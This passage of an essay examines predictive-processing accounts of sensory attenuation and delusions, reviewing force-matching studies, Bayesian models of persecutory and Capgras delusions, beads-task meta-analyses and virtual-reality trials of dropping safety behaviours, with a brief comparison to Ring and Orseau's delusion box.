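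Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues measured an effect of this kind in 2003. A motor pressed lightly on a person's finger, and the person then tried to match the force by pressing on that finger with the other hand. People consistently pressed too hard. They were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor, so the error came from how a direct push felt, not from poor memory of the force. When two people took turns pressing each other's fingers, trying to match the force they had just felt, the pushes grew stronger and stronger. If each person felt their own push at 80 percent of its strength, for instance, the force would be about six times as great after eight turns.

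In 2005 Shergill and colleagues gave the matching task to people with schizophrenia, who overshot less than healthy people did because they attenuated their own touch less. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* discusses this kind of reduced attenuation as possible evidence for weak priors, since it seems to accompany hallucinations and delusions.

Harriet Brown and colleagues built an active inference model of the force-matching task in 2013. Their simulated agent had to reduce its sensory precision in order to press at all, so its own push felt weaker than the same force from outside, and it pressed too hard. When the researchers limited this reduction, the agent stopped moving. Making its prior beliefs more precise got it moving again. It then matched the force accurately, but it wrongly inferred that something outside was pushing against it. In this model, overprecise priors compensate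 for too little sensory attenuation, so one person can have both. That could reconcile some of the conflicting findings about psychosis, though a simulation can't show that patients' brains compensate in this way.

In the older explanation of attenuation, the brain sends a copy of the motor command, called an *efference copy*, to its sensory areas. It uses this copy to predict what the movement will feel like and subtracts the prediction from the sensation. The movement doesn't depend on attenuation in this explanation, whereas in Brown and colleagues' account the brain couldn't start the movement without it.

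Both accounts explain why people press too hard. Idei, Ohata and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle*, note that attenuation weakens if a sensation arrives late or in the wrong place. The efference copy explains this directly, because such a sensation doesn't match the prediction. A general reduction in sensory precision would not by itself explain why mismatched sensations are attenuated less.

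Idei and colleagues also tested whether a simulated robot could learn attenuation. The robot moved its arm near a red object, which either followed its hand or moved independently. After training, its sensory areas responded less when the robot itself was moving the object. The network had learned to represent a single cause for the hand and object at a higher level, and it gave very precise priors to the sensory areas below.

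However, minimizing free energy didn't guarantee this result. When the researchers weakened the built-in influence of priors on the sensory areas, the network didn't develop normal attenuation, even though its prediction error on the training data was lower than before. Whether an agent learns to discount its own sensations therefore depends on how its model is organized.

Attenuation, as Brown and colleagues explain it, is the effect in these experiments closest to sensory tampering, because a healthy brain routinely plays down accurate evidence that contradicts its prediction. But warming the thermometer's bulb leaves the room cold, whereas here the arm really does rise, so the prediction comes true and the senses soon confirm it. Attenuation also doesn't appear to be a choice. It made Shergill's participants worse at matching a force even though they were trying to match it, and people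 can't switch it off to tickle themselves.

None of these experiments let participants choose between changing the world and changing their senses. One that did might teach people to expect a tone and then give them two buttons. One button would start a distant tone generator, and the other would play a recording of the tone through their headphones. Both would sound identical, but a separate display would show whether the generator was running. If participants understood both buttons and still preferred the recording when it took no less effort, they would be choosing the expected input over the event that normally causes it. The experimenters would also have to make sure that participants cared whether the generator was running. Otherwise, participants who chose the recording would not be deceiving themselves about anything that mattered to them.

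## Delusions: clinical observation and treatment trials

Unlike participants in the hallucination experiments, people with delusions make choices every day about what evidence reaches them. Someone with a *persecutory delusion*, an unfounded belief that others intend to harm them, may stay at home, avoid eye contact with strangers or get off a bus early. The belief could survive because they misread the evidence against it, collect too little evidence, or, in the case closest to sensory tampering, act so that the evidence never reaches them.

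### Prediction errors that need explaining

In 1974 the psychologist Brendan Maher proposed that a delusion is a hypothesis people reach by normal reasoning to explain an unusual experience. *Delusional Predictions and Explanations* (Parrott, 2019) traces predictive-processing accounts of delusion back to this idea. In these accounts the experience need not be conscious, and delusions come from a fault in how the brain handles prediction errors.

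Suppose a woman on a bus notices a stranger glancing at her. Her brain would normally treat the glance as noise, but if it gives the prediction error too much precision, the glance seems to need an explanation. Say she starts with a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the other passengers are spying on her. If she thinks each glance is three times as likely if they are spying as if they aren't, seven glances raise her suspicion to 69 percent. If she thinks each glance is only 1.05 times as likely, seven glances raise it to about 0.14 percent.

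In *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis*, Adams, Stephan and colleagues (2013) attribute delusions, hallucinations and reduced sensory attenuation to one fault, "an aberrant encoding of precision". Paul Fletcher and Chris Frith took a related view in 2009. Parrott cites them among theorists who think the same process could explain both abnormal perception and abnormal belief.

Theorists disagree about how precision goes wrong in delusions. Philip Corlett proposes that the brain signals prediction errors with too much precision, while *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* proposes that priors have too little. Either fault gives new evidence too much weight. Hohwy has suggested the opposite, that people with delusions rely too heavily on their expectations.

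Giving too much weight to each new observation might explain how a delusion starts, but it should also make the delusion easy to abandon. *Models of persecutory delusions* similarly criticizes the theory that patients attach too much significance to irrelevant events, because that theory doesn't explain why their beliefs become impossible to correct.

One way to reconcile the two is to separate levels of the brain's model. *A continuum hypothesis of psychotomimetic rapid antidepressants* describes a recent version in which priors are too weak in early perception, perhaps mainly at the start of the illness, while abstract beliefs later become too strong. The woman on the bus would first find too many glances significant, then interpret every glance through her belief in spies. This fits the course of a delusion, but a theory that allows both weak and strong priors could fit almost any result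 unless researchers measure both levels in the same patients over time.

### Why such an improbable belief?

People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Parrott accepts that faulty prediction errors could explain why a woman stops believing that the person in front of her is her mother. But he objects that they don't explain why she comes to believe in an alien impostor instead of deciding that her mother has changed her appearance, suspecting that she herself has a brain injury, or suspending judgment. He compares this to someone who always holidays in Spain but goes to Greece one year. High prices in Spain explain why the traveller didn't go there, but not why he chose Greece.

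Parrott also argues that no brain can consider every possible hypothesis, so some mechanism must produce a shortlist. The idea of an alien impostor is so implausible that it normally wouldn't be on the list, and a theory of how people weigh the listed hypotheses doesn't explain how that idea got there.

Ryan McKay has shown that a Bayesian model can produce the Capgras delusion even from a prior probability of 0.00027. With a prior that low, an impostor becomes the more probable explanation only if the woman's experience is about 3,700 times as likely with an impostor as without one. McKay therefore adds a bias towards hypotheses that explain the experience well, however improbable they were beforehand. Parrott replies that the bias and the prior also need explaining.

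Corlett and his colleagues answer that people draw on their own fears and their culture, but Parrott thinks this just restates the question. *Everything is connected* offers a more specific mechanism. In its simulation, feedback became less reliable for judgments about both playing cards and people, but the resulting delusions became social only when the model included mood. This could explain why many delusions are about threats, though not why one person fears the neighbours and another fears the devil.

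Defenders could also say that the brain produces its shortlist by minimizing prediction error. Parrott answers that such models assume a set of candidates to search, so they don't explain how an alien impostor became one of them. He still considers predictive processing a useful partial explanation. He also exempts from his criticism delusions that aren't outlandish, such as a false belief that a partner is unfaithful, and many persecutory beliefs are no stranger than that.

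### Reinterpreting contrary evidence

Researchers test for a *bias against disconfirmatory evidence* by asking people to rate several interpretations of an event as they receive more information. Someone with the bias keeps favouring their first interpretation even after the new information counts against it.

*Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics* (Samson, Livet and colleagues, 2024) graded 128 results from 16 meta-analyses. For this bias, people with schizophrenia and current delusions differed from various comparison groups by small-to-medium to medium-to-large amounts, but the evidence was of poor or poor-to-moderate quality. Samples were small, estimates were imprecise, and the analyses didn't account for confounding factors. The meta-analysis behind these results, *Association of the Jumping to Conclusions and Evidence Integration Biases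 With Delusions* (McLean, Mattiske and Balzan, 2016), found only eight suitable studies of the bias.

Samson and colleagues found stronger evidence on *belief inflexibility*, or difficulty re-evaluating a belief once formed. Among patients with delusions, inflexibility had a medium-to-large association with conviction, and the evidence was of moderate-to-high quality. However, some interviews that measure inflexibility ask patients whether they could be mistaken about their delusion. This is close to asking how firmly they hold it, so the overlap may have inflated the association.

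In the same kind of task, people also show *liberal acceptance*, which means they rate absurd interpretations as more plausible than they are. This is relevant to Parrott's question about implausible hypotheses, but the evidence is again poor. The task supplies the absurd interpretation, so it can't show how a patient would come up with one.

Treatments that target these biases have achieved little. Metacognitive training, which teaches patients to notice errors in their thinking, had an effect of only 0.16 standard deviations on cognitive biases across 19 studies with 931 participants. The effect was not statistically significant in the 14 randomized trials alone.

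### Deciding on little evidence

In the *beads task*, a participant knows that one jar contains 85 percent red beads and 15 percent blue, and another jar the reverse. The experimenter draws beads from one of the jars until the participant decides which jar it is. One red bead makes the mostly red jar 85 percent likely, and a second raises this to 97 percent. In a harder version, with a 60:40 split, two red beads make it only 69 percent likely. Researchers say that participants who decide after very few beads are *jumping to conclusions*.

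In *Psychosis, delusions and the "jumping to conclusions" reasoning bias*, Taylor, Dudley and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of the most extreme haste in reaching conclusions. The odds of this behaviour were four to six times as high in people with psychosis as in healthy people and people with other mental health problems.

The connection with delusions themselves is weaker. Among people with psychosis, those who jumped to conclusions had about 1.5 times the odds of having delusions (95 percent confidence interval 1.12 to 2.05). The correlation between the number of beads drawn and the severity of delusions was only −0.09, with an interval that included zero. *Jumping to conclusions about the beads task* (Ross, McKay and colleagues, 2015) combined 38 samples totaling 2,237 people. In the general population, people with more delusional ideas drew slightly fewer beads (a correlation of −0.10).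 The correlation was similar among people with current delusions (−0.13), but with only 263 of them it could have arisen by chance.

People who aren't ill can also decide hastily. *A replication study of JTC bias, genetic liability for psychosis and delusional ideation* compared 1,261 patients with 1,282 siblings of patients and 1,525 healthy people. Patients were about five times as likely as healthy people to jump to conclusions, and siblings about four times as likely. So and Kwok (2015), in *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions*, found that patients decided hastily but delusion-prone people who weren't patients did not. On the easier task, people who were not prone to delusions were hastier than those who were.

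Haste could help a delusion form, but the beads task is less informative about what keeps it going. *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions* points out that standard versions don't examine which kind of evidence people gather. A patient who looks only for signs of danger could collect a great deal of evidence and still never test the belief. Stopping early in the task also makes the sample smaller but doesn't falsify it, because the beads really do come from the jar.

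### Acting so that the evidence never arrives

Almost all patients with persecutory delusions report taking precautions against the harm they fear, according to *Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions* (Freeman, Bradley and colleagues, 2016), which cites studies from 2001 and 2007. Psychologists call these precautions *safety behaviours*. The most common is to avoid the feared place. Patients who do go out may avoid eye contact, keep their distance, make themselves less visible or look for escape routes.

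When no attack comes, the patient can conclude that the precaution prevented it. Freeman and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks, "The reason I wasn't attacked was because I quickly got off the bus". This inference needn't involve any error in weighing evidence, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a patient is 80 percent sure that strangers mean to attack him. He thinks that if he is right, he has a 50 percent chance of being attacked on each outing without precautions and a 5 percent chance with them. If he is wrong, nobody will attack him. He then goes out five times and nothing happens.

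| | With precautions | Without precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack per outing, if the belief is true | 5% | 50% |
| Conviction after five safe outings | 76% | 11% |
| Total surprisal of the five safe outings (nats) | 0.20 | 1.49 |

He updates by Bayes' rule in both columns. With precautions, five safe outings barely count against the delusion, because he expected the precautions to keep him safe even if it were true.

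The last row also shows why a surprise minimizer has a reason to keep the precautions. With them, the agent expects to be safe, so its total surprisal stays lower than it would without them, however many safe outings follow. An agent that valued information would have a reason to drop them, because only an outing without precautions properly tests the belief.

Patients have a more obvious motive, which is to avoid being hurt. Someone who gets off a bus early is trying to prevent an attack, and the loss of evidence is a side effect. Staying at home resembles retreating to a dark room more than warming a thermometer's bulb. Looking away from people's faces comes closer to interfering with the senses, but it makes the input less informative rather than false. Some precautions, such as greater vigilance, increase the input. So none of these precautions clearly counts as sensory tampering.

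### Trials of dropping the precautions

The 2016 trial by Freeman and colleagues tested whether safety behaviours help to maintain delusions. Thirty patients, each at least 50 percent convinced of a persecutory delusion, used a headset to enter a virtual lift and underground train. The researchers added more computer-generated people over seven short sessions in one day, which lasted about half an hour in total.

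The researchers told all the patients that entering feared situations would help them learn they were safer than they thought. They encouraged half to use whatever precautions gave them confidence. They asked the other half to drop their precautions and do nearly the opposite, for instance by walking up to the virtual passengers and looking straight at them. Before and after the virtual sessions, each patient also spent five minutes in a real situation they found frightening, such as a walk to the local shop.

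| Average result | Dropped precautions | Kept precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction at the start of the day | 79.8% | 78.5% |
| Conviction at the end of the day | 46.5% | 67.6% |
| Distress on the first real outing (0–100) | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Distress on the second real outing (0–100) | 31.6 | 49.3 |
| Distance walked in the fullest carriage | 37.0 m | 25.5 m |

After adjustment for starting scores, dropping precautions reduced conviction by 22.0 percentage points more than exposure alone (95 percent confidence interval 3.2 to 40.9). The distances walked suggest that patients followed the instructions, since the two groups had walked about equally far in an empty carriage.

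These results support the claim that safety behaviours help to maintain delusions, but the trial was small and lasted one day. Patients and researchers knew who was in which group. One group was also told in its instructions that their defences weren't what kept them safe, which could explain some of the change. But conviction fell gradually over the sessions, as one would expect if the patients were learning from experience.

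A larger trial did not find the same advantage. In *Automated virtual reality cognitive therapy versus virtual reality mental relaxation therapy*, Freeman, Lister and colleagues (2023) assigned 80 patients to four half-hour sessions of one of two treatments. In one, a virtual coach in a shopping centre encouraged patients to drop their defences. In the other, patients practised relaxation on a virtual beach or in a virtual forest. The assessors didn't know which treatment each patient had received.

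Both groups improved greatly, but their conviction at the end of treatment differed by only 2.16 percentage points, with an interval from −12.77 to 8.44. That interval excludes a difference as large as the 22 points in the earlier trial, although the earlier trial used a different comparison treatment. There was no untreated group, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from either treatment.

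The trial shows that this treatment was no better than relaxation, but it can't show whether giving up safety behaviours weakens delusions, because the coached patients and the relaxation group gave them up to a similar extent.

Other trials give some support to the 2016 result. In a Dutch trial that Freeman and colleagues describe, 116 patients received either 16 sessions of virtual-reality therapy or a place on a waiting list. The therapy reduced persecutory thoughts, and a reduction in defensive behaviour statistically accounted for the benefit. Compared with usual care, a six-session programme called gameChange moderately reduced paranoia among patients with the most severe difficulties. Neither comparison rules out the general benefits of attention and treatment as an explanation.

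### Whether people believe what they want to believe

A patient might protect a delusion because it offers something they want, such as a better opinion of themselves. Rossi-Goldthorpe, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Paranoia, self-deception and overconfidence*, tested whether paranoia was linked to this kind of motive in 663 people recruited online. Participants judged whether each of 80 blended images contained more of a face or more of a scene, then judged them again after seeing a partner's bet. They earned a bonus if a collaborator's bet was right and lost money if a competitor's was right. The bets were right exactly half the time, so the best strategy was to ignore them.

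The researchers counted a response as self-deceptive if a participant changed an earlier answer to agree with a collaborator or disagree with a competitor. People who scored high on a paranoia questionnaire did this more often, although paranoia accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation. They were also more confident in the changed answers. Such changes were most common for the images that were hardest to judge.

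Motive had some effect on participants in general, who tended to see what would earn them money. But the researchers found no sign that whether the partner was a collaborator or a competitor mattered more to paranoid people than to others. In their model, paranoid people's extra self-deception came from unstable beliefs about the task, which the researchers interpret as paranoid people distrusting their own perception. In a second experiment with 324 people, the bets were right 75 percent of the time, and paranoid participants deceived themselves less than in the first.

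Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues suggest that self-deception may protect paranoid people's self-esteem. Misweighted inference explains much of the same pattern, because someone who distrusts their own eyes will rely more on other cues, even useless ones. The researchers also didn't test whether the results hold for people with confirmed delusions.

Clinical evidence for a self-protective motive is mixed. Samson and colleagues report that people with persecutory delusions credit themselves for success and blame outside causes for failure more than healthy people do, with a small-to-medium effect. The difference depends heavily on the questionnaire, and one widely used measure shows almost no difference. *Everything is connected* notes that persecutory delusions are associated with low self-esteem and negative mood, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they preserve a good opinion of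 oneself.

In *All thinking is 'wishful' thinking*, Kruglanski, Jaśko and Friston (2020) combine active inference with a psychological theory of why people seek or avoid knowledge. They reject the usual contrast between reasoning and motivation, and argue that motivation is needed to form any belief. If they are right, finding a motive behind a delusion wouldn't distinguish it from an ordinary belief or show that the person had tampered with the evidence.

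In active inference, it also matters which expectation a patient acts on. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* compares self-evidencing to a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an agent that expects to be drinking coffee acts until it has a cup in its hand. A patient who expects an attack doesn't try to bring one about, but takes precautions to fulfill his expectation of staying safe. His belief in attackers determines which precautions he takes. He stays safe, but the precautions keep him from finding out that he would have been safe without them.

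### Comparison with the delusion box

Ring and Orseau's delusion box replaces an agent's input and leaves its reasoning intact. A person with a delusion receives largely genuine input but misinterprets it or avoids part of it. The agent programs the box knowing that the output will be false, whereas a patient who crosses the road to avoid a stranger believes the danger is real. The prediction-seeking agent blinds itself so that it has nothing left to predict, but many patients watch their surroundings more closely than other people do.

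The headset in the virtual-reality trials replaced much more of the patients' sensory input than their delusions did. The patients knew that the passengers were computer-generated, yet in the 2016 trial they became less fearful in the real world. Artificial input can therefore help correct a belief if the person knows where the input comes from and the input tests something the belief predicts.

Delusions often make life miserable, though they should make it more predictable if they successfully reduce surprise. In the 2016 trial, 18 of the 30 patients had severe anxiety and 16 had severe depression. *Altered Perception of Environmental Volatility During Social Learning in Emerging Psychosis* reports that patients with paranoid delusions have a higher risk of suicide.

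Distress isn't the same as surprisal, though, since someone certain of being attacked could be terrified but not surprised when it happened. The stronger objection is that the predicted attacks don't come. In the example with five outings, a man without the delusion would not be at all surprised to be safe, while the deluded man accumulates 0.20 nats of surprisal even with precautions. Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues also cite earlier laboratory work in which paranoid people expected their surroundings to change more than others did, which suggests that the world seemed less predictable to them.

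Defenders of the predictive account can reply that surprise may fall at one level of the brain's model and rise at another. *Altered Perception of Environmental Volatility During Social Learning in Emerging Psychosis* describes the proposal that abstract, delusional beliefs explain away prediction errors that are too precise. For the woman on the bus, belief in a conspiracy might explain twenty otherwise puzzling glances. If each glance had a surprisal of 3 nats without the belief and 1 nat with it, the belief would reduce total surprisal by 40 nats, far more than a few outings on which nothing happened would add.

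But free energy combines the errors at every level, so a fall at one level doesn't show that the total fell. None of these studies measured the total before and after a delusion formed. The woman could also make the glances less surprising by learning that passengers often look around for no particular reason. That belief would lower her surprisal without predicting attacks that never come, so a surprise minimizer that could consider both beliefs would have no reason to prefer the conspiracy.
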